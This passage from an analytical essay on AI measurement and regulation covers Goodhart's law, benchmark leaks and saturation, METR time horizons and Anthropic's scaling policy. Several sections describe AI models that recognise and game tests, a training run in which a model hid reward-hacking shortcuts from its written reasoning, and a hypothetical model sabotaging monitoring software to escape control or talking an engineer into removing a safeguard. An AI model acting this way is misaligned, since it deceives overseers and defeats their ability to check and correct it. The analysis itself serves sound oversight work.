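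A denominator helps only where a harm consists of separate events that someone can count. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* showed no more than three socio-economic or environmental incidents in any year, probably because such harms fit poorly in a database of individual events, not because they are rare. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are very common, widely spread or too private to report. Deliberate attacks are also hard to measure because criminals don't disclose their failed attempts.

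Even a good rate may not show who should act. Uber was testing the car involved in the fatal Tempe crash, and it suspended its self-driving operations afterward. But no single company controls the many tools that make deepfakes, and nobody can recall copies that anonymous users already have. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in 2020, but found no similar benefit from later international declarations and laws. Their risk estimates are rough because they rely on news reports and the popularity of eight software projects. Still, where many models contribute to the same harm, a platform that spreads the results may be easier to regulate than each developer.

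### A role for the people affected

People affected by an AI system's decisions may notice harms that its developer never thought to measure, and they can dispute how the developer has defined harm or fairness. Kaminski describes a proposed Washington state law that would have required regulators to consult affected groups when writing rules, and a federal bill that would have required companies to consult them when assessing their systems.

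Consultation can take a lot of time from people who already bear most of the harm, and it may change nothing. EU data protection law requires companies to seek people's views only "where appropriate", and Kaminski notes that official guidance lets them do so with a simple survey. Complaint systems have a similar weakness, since people won't use ones they don't know about or find too burdensome.

American environmental law gives the public a firmer role by requiring those responsible for certain projects to publish an assessment of the likely effects before the projects begin, so that people can debate it. Under a similar rule, the welfare office would have to publish its estimate of $5,000 per false accusation before using the system. Claimants could then argue that the figure was too low, or that no savings would justify accusing them without a hearing.

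## Why measures lose their value once they are used

Publishing a measure lets the people affected challenge it, but it also shows a firm what to aim at. In its general form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described this tendency in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. A central bank might notice that prices rise after a certain kind of deposit grows, and limit those deposits to keep prices down. Banks then move the money into accounts that the limit doesn't cover, and the deposits stop predicting prices.

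### How a proxy and its goal come apart

A regulator who can't measure a goal directly has to use a proxy, something measurable that has tracked the goal so far, but only while nothing depended on the measurement.

Suppose an AI developer has 100 hours to spend on a model before release. An hour of safety work adds one point to the model's safety and one point to its score on a safety test. An hour of practice for the test adds three points to the score and nothing to safety. While nobody cares about the score, the developer has no reason to practise, and a score of 60 reflects 60 hours of safety work. Then a regulator makes 60 the pass mark. The developer can now pass with 20 hours of practice and spend the other 80 on new features.

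A score can also mislead when nobody has trained the model to do well on the test. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that score probably reflects luck as well as quality. If luck and real quality vary equally between versions, only about half of the released version's lead over the average is real. Trying more versions increases both the lead and the number of points in it that come from luck.

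Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is the best-known case of a firm meeting a test but not its purpose. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recall that the US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the cheating in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected a test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. An emissions cap lets carmakers choose how to comply, and Volkswagen used that freedom to satisfy only the test.

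Gasser and colleagues see the same danger for AI at two levels. A developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. A model could also learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. A test by outsiders doesn't retrain a finished model, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that AI models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on. Evaluations affect a model when its developer trains it on the test or something similar, or uses the scores to choose between versions. Developers do this often enough for the danger to be real.

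### Tests that leak into training

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published test questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks (public sets of test questions) had accidentally got into the training data. Gasser and colleagues note that Meta's report on Llama 2 identified similar contamination. Suppose a model can work out the answers to half the questions on a 100-question test, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100. It will score about 65 rather than 50, and a lower score on new questions may be the only sign of the memorisation.

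Whether such a leak is dangerous depends on the purpose of the test. If a model has memorised the right responses to a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, it looks safer than it is. If it has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, it looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold gains nothing from a leak that raises the model's score. Regulators should therefore worry about leaks mostly in tests of good behaviour, and worry more about models scoring below their real ability in tests of dangerous ability.

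### Tests that become too easy

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it, so their scores no longer separate them. The clearest recent example is the time horizon, METR's measure of AI ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert, not by how long the AI system works. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

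If a model succeeds at almost everything, that point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few failures determine where the curve crosses. In January 2026 METR tried to prevent this problem by enlarging its set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table combines figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with an estimate for a later model from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

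| Model | Tasks | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | New | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

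The new tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, and its interval was as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 had been before the new tasks. In May, 99 days after releasing the new tasks, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A wide interval matters if a rule depends on the result. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes that limit, so the test can't show whether the model has crossed it. If the law applies only when the lower end of the interval exceeds 24 hours, the developer benefits from a saturated test, because more uncertainty makes the limit harder to trigger. If the law applies as soon as the upper end exceeds 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would need the safeguards, and its developer would have a good reason to pay for better tests.

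The estimates also have weaknesses that the intervals don't fully reflect. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people could put a time horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which time horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation. That reassures forecasters, but a threshold usually depends on the level a particular model has reached.

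Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

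### What longer tasks can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these take more work to build and to time. Having three experts complete a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that the idea of a time horizon makes sense for tasks that take weeks. Most projects of that length break down into shorter ones, much as a school test with a hundred sums is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

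METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks, and the growth continued. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

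METR also added tasks that a computer can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that every model fails distinguishes between them no better than one that every model passes, though it will become informative once some models improve. Tasks marked by people also need expert graders, so outsiders can't repeat them as easily as automatic tests. Expert judgement matters for Anthropic's threshold on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the unpublished evidence on this subject had several plausible interpretations.

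Tests and real work may be drifting apart through a form of Goodhart's law. Reinforcement learning and most tests both work best where a computer can check the answer, so developers train models hardest on the kind of task that testers find easiest to mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google reported from their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real work, and the extrapolation adds its own errors. But a regulator could be badly wrong to read a time horizon as the length of job that a model can do in an office.

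### Models that recognise tests

Even a new, difficult test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to Gasser and colleagues, researchers have direct evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations and even work out their purpose. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests that might run after they submit an answer. These examples don't establish how often this happens, and recognising a test isn't misconduct in itself. Developers have nevertheless begun to treat evaluation awareness as part of risk assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

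A model that hides a dangerous ability or behaves unusually well during tests looks safer than it is. For example, by the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the model recognises 90% of the trials and always behaves well in those, only 300 trials count, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises every trial, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. To correct for this, testers would have to know how often the model recognises a trial.

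The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is the most obvious place to look for signs of misbehavior. But this evidence can also lose its value when training puts pressure on it, as Google found in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly, had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Over the course of training, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

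If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. Someone who only read the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator who fined developers for every shortcut mentioned in their models' reasoning would risk creating the same pressure.

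### Better tests and secret tests

The simplest response is to build better tests. Testers can write harder questions, keep them secret and replace them before developers can train on them. METR, for example, keeps some of its tasks private and tests open models on them only through hosting companies that can avoid retaining the data.

Secrecy works well against leaks. Surprise also helps against cheating like Volkswagen's, because software has more trouble detecting a test when its makers don't know what the test will look like. But a secret test can saturate as quickly as a public one, and a model may recognise it from signs that the test's designers overlooked. Outsiders also can't repeat a secret test, which removes one of the main advantages of a measurable criterion. A regulator could recover some of that advantage by sharing the questions with several independent laboratories and publishing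 each set once it goes out of use.

Gasser and colleagues accept that better tests are necessary, but object that replacing one failed test after another treats each failure as a flaw in that test, when the cause is the pressure on developers to score well. They think every metric will eventually become unreliable under enough pressure. That seems too strong, because a metric's reliability depends on how easily developers can raise the score without changing what it is meant to measure. A model can't complete a long simulated cyberattack without considerable hacking ability. It is much easier to teach a model to refuse a fixed list of harmful requests without making it refuse similar ones.

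### Reviewing the measures themselves

Their own remedy starts with procedures that examine the measures as well as the AI systems. In their example, a platform tells an AI system to maximise engagement, and the system learns to promote divisive material because that keeps people scrolling. The platform would regularly bring together its engineers, outside researchers and affected users to ask who was being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, as well as whether engagement had risen.

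Gasser and colleagues point to American guidance on AI-enabled medical devices as an early model. Under this guidance, a company can write a plan that sets out beforehand how it will change its device and check each change. The plan is a useful precedent for agreeing on revisions in advance, though it mainly covers changes to the device rather than to the test.

They also favour separate metrics over one combined score. For hiring software, one metric would measure whether it still performs well with applicants from different places and periods. Several metrics are harder to game than one, provided they don't share a weakness. If a model recognises all the tests, good results on several are no more convincing than a good result on one.

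For the same reason, they want evaluators with different incentives. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instruments used to confirm its shape were miscalibrated and nobody had done an effective independent check. Hubble was an easier case than AI because the mirror's error stayed the same while engineers worked out how to correct it, whereas developers can train a new model after every change to a test.

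Finally, every major evaluation would expire on a set date unless someone had shown that it still tracked the danger. Reviewers would watch for warning signs, such as sudden saturation, top models getting nearly the same score, test questions leaking into training data, or test scores that improve while real-world results don't. They would also ask why a measure had failed. If models had memorised a safety test, for instance, reviewers should ask what the developer had gained from a high score before commissioning another test.

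METR's experience suggests that a fixed expiry date for a test may come too late. Its enlarged set of tasks lasted 99 days before METR warned about its upper range, so an annual review, like the one California requires for safety frameworks, could leave a useless test in force for months. It would be safer to let a test expire early if, for example, the best model passed 90% of it or the confidence interval exceeded an agreed width. The rule also needs a default for when no replacement is ready. Developers would benefit from delay if the requirement lapsed, but they would have a reason to help build the next test if they had to act as though their models had crossed the threshold.

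Revising a test can change a model's result even when the model stays the same. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. GPT-5 would have exceeded a three-hour limit because METR had changed the tasks. Every revision is also a chance to adjust a criterion to suit a particular model. An independent body should therefore control the revisions and, where it can, publish results on the old and new versions together, as METR did.

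### Whether procedures decay too

Procedures for reviewing measures can also lose their value. Companies can learn which explanations satisfy a review panel, just as they learn which answers pass a test. A panel that meets every year may start approving the same benchmarks out of habit, or come to depend on the industry for its experts. Gasser and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that monitoring after release may also lose its value over time, and they want civil society groups and others to hold the reviewers to account. But those groups can also become predictable or lose interest, so adding another layer of review only recreates the problem there.

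A procedure's loss of value is probably harder to see than a test's. METR's widening confidence intervals were a visible sign that it was running out of tasks, but a careless review leaves no such sign.

Testing the reviewers is a partial answer, as SaferAI did when it slipped false probabilities into an expert's list. A regulator could give a panel several benchmarks, including one it knew had leaked into training, and see whether the panel noticed. But this test would also be a measurement, and reviewers could learn to spot the planted benchmark without getting better at finding real faults, so the regulator would have to keep changing the test.

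Gasser and colleagues say that existing institutions can't yet govern in this way, so their remedy is largely untested. METR has done some of what they recommend by publishing its doubts about its own measure and changing the tasks. But no law depended on its time horizons, so METR could admit that the upper range was unreliable without invalidating anyone's permission to release a model. A regulator that based a limit on the same test would find this much harder to admit.

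## What happened when one company applied fixed thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds from September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies a few months later, so Anthropic's has the longest record of the three. By early 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

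### The 2023 design

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. A model that reached a higher AI Safety Level (ASL) needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

In a February 2026 post, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. It expected to need their help at the higher levels, since one company probably couldn't protect a model from state hackers.

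The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic could not count information that people got from other companies' language models, so it could not use a rival's dangerous model to justify its own.

### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

The design first ran into trouble in biology. Claude models began passing most of the biology tests Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing a lot of biology is only part of what it takes to help someone make a weapon.

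An example with invented figures shows why such a test can give strong evidence that a model is harmless but only weak evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones pass a biology quiz. Testers who initially see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that estimate to under 1% if the model fails, but raise it only to 26% if it passes. Once every new model passes, testers therefore learn almost nothing from the quiz.

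Anthropic looked for stronger evidence and supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, so even a clear result would have applied to an outdated model.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, before it was certain they were needed. The safeguards included classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later described the costs as reasonable. This is how a threshold with a safety margin should work, since the company wasted little if its suspicion was wrong. But the same uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else, because a company that can say only that it cannot rule out a danger has a weak case for asking its rivals to add safeguards too.

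Switching on safeguards also doesn't guarantee that they work. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The capability threshold determined when the safeguards were due, but someone still had to check that they were working.

### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, kept capability thresholds but changed what follows from them. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but says it cannot commit to the industry list on its own. It will try to follow that list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company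 will also set further goals in a public roadmap and openly grade its progress, but it doesn't treat the roadmap as binding.

Ambiguous tests were one reason for the change. Another was that governments were now prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and the safety debate had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

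Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The Future of Life Institute's panel later criticised Anthropic, among others, for retreating from promises to pause. Some of the company's reasons for the revision are stronger than others. Ambiguous tests are a reason for wider margins, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, but they do not in themselves justify a weaker commitment. The feasibility argument is better, since a promise that cannot be kept offers no protection. The competition argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, when the policy did not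 allow rivals' models to lower the standard. Companies commit in advance largely to resist such pressure. In the policy's favour, Anthropic had to revise its promise publicly and give reasons, and it did so before a model reached the higher levels.

### A staff survey in place of a test

Next, the tests for the danger of AI automating AI research became too easy. With the new policy, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

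METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that their responses were a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so, and in its original review METR (2026)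 objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on different evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the company's evidence to go on.

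METR also objected that Anthropic's question was too narrow. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study, research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

### Doubling the rate of progress

The policy in force since 8 July 2026 covers both possibilities. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

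- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities.
- The comparison is with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling.
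- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote gives an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. A developer progressing at double the rate would achieve that 81-fold gain in one year. More generally, at r times the normal rate, the yearly gain is 9ʳ.

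Researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to produce this. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster work brings diminishing returns. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour.

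Combining the footnote's example with Cotra's model gives a rough way to convert a researcher's speed-up, L, into an overall rate of progress:

rate = (1 + √L) / 2

A ninefold speed-up gives a rate of 2, which is the threshold, while a fourfold speed-up gives only 1.5. The formula leaves out that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra allows for this by raising her estimate of the required speed-up to about tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

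The formula shows why claims about productivity can't settle whether a company has crossed the threshold. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Under the formula, doubling researchers' productivity would put the rate of progress at only about 1.2. Staff surveys have given higher productivity figures, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it asked or how long people spent on their answers.

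### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next assessment on 14 August. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had a model, called "Model 2", that appeared stronger than any it had released and that it did not plan to release. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report.

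The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The two versions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would think the threshold was still some way off and wouldn't know that the company might already have crossed it.

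In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

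### What METR found in November

METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

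The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean if the normal yearly gain were ninefold, as in the policy's example.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Yearly gain if the normal gain is 9-fold |
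|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 81-fold |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 | 17-fold to 729-fold |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

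Choosing the baseline was just as difficult. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the real acceleration was smaller than 1.9, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress to avoid a slow baseline, but somebody still has to decide which period that was.

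METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. By the formula above, that would give a rate of about 2.2, close to METR's overall estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The policy requires only that a substantial role for automation be plausible, so this condition was much easier to meet than the doubling.

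Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends partly on which end of the main confidence interval is used, as with a limit on time horizons. The rate has doubled at the upper end, 2.8, but not at the lower end, 1.5. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which end to use, whereas Anterola and colleagues' proposed limit for hacking does.

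### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its own decision in its prospectus, a document that a company must file in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared the successive versions. The first, filed on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before. At that stage the prospectus said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

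On 10 November the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the prospectus first because investors can sue over a misleading one.

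The words "or expect" had a practical purpose, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for the scores may add safeguards too late. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold while the published measurements were still inconclusive, despite commercial pressure to find itself below it, which counts in its favour. It also had less to lose than it would have had under the 2023 design. At this threshold, the company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better methods for finding ways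 around its safeguards. These measures do not include a pause, and all of them were already among the goals it had announced in February.

Anthropic recommends far more demanding measures for the whole industry at the same threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to meeting this standard on its own. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

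### Who could check the answer

The factor of two made the disagreement much more precise. Anthropic, METR and Cotra could argue about whether the rate was 1.4, 1.9 or above 2. A threshold of "significant" acceleration would have let each use a different standard without anyone noticing. The number also made it possible to see that "less than a factor of 2" left out something important. The number alone could not determine which index to use, which years to compare, or how much weight to give a forecast.

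Very few people had the evidence to judge those questions. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic's own decision relied on. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

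Outsiders can test only public models, as Kinniment and colleagues did later in November, and their results can differ from those that include internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone were consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Including the newer internal models made that explanation much less likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

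METR's independence has grown, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. In November, METR described only a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had used that right. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to progress faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing them, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the danger the threshold is meant to limit. It is a much weaker argument against showing them to a public authority, which could examine the evidence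 without passing it on to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office can already demand information from developers.

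## Written arguments for safety and outside review

By late 2026, many of Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether its models were dangerous, so the company had to argue the point instead. Aviation and nuclear power do this formally with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer can write one even for a harm that has no pass mark. The evidence can include test scores, monitoring records or expert opinion, as long as the developer explains how it supports the conclusion, and readers can then dispute any step.

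### A short safety case

Suppose an AI company wants its engineers to use a new model to edit the software that monitors its other models. The model might secretly plant a flaw in that software, and a later model might use the flaw to escape the company's control. The table outlines a safety case for this use, with invented figures.

| Part | In this example | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model plants a flaw that leads to severe harm is acceptably low | The company judges what counts as severe and how low is low enough |
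| Setting | Six months, 1,000 edits, no internet access | Logs can confirm it |
| Argument | The model rarely attempts sabotage, monitors catch most attempts, and engineers can repair most flaws in time | Judged |
| Evidence | No sabotage in 3,000 test edits; monitors missed 8 of 400 flaws that testers planted | Measured |
| Objections considered | The model may recognise tests, or attempt sabotage only where the monitors are weak | Partly measured |
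| Remaining doubt | The model could talk an engineer into removing a safeguard | Judged |
| Conditions that void the case | More training, new tools, internet access, or any real sabotage attempt | Logs show most of them |

By the 3/n rule, the 3,000 clean tests put the rate of attempted sabotage at no more than about 0.1%, or one attempt in 1,000 edits. The monitors miss about 2% of flaws. Engineers judge that a missed flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to severe harm before anyone repairs it. The risk over six months is then

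1,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. Logs and tests supply the first three numbers. The fourth is an educated guess, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in any of the others.

Judgement also affects how the company uses the measurements. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, only 300 count, and the risk rises to 1 in 500. If it also attempts sabotage only where the monitors are weak, they might miss half of its attempts, which raises the risk further to 1 in 200. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the model persuades an engineer to remove a safeguard, because none of the tests cover that.

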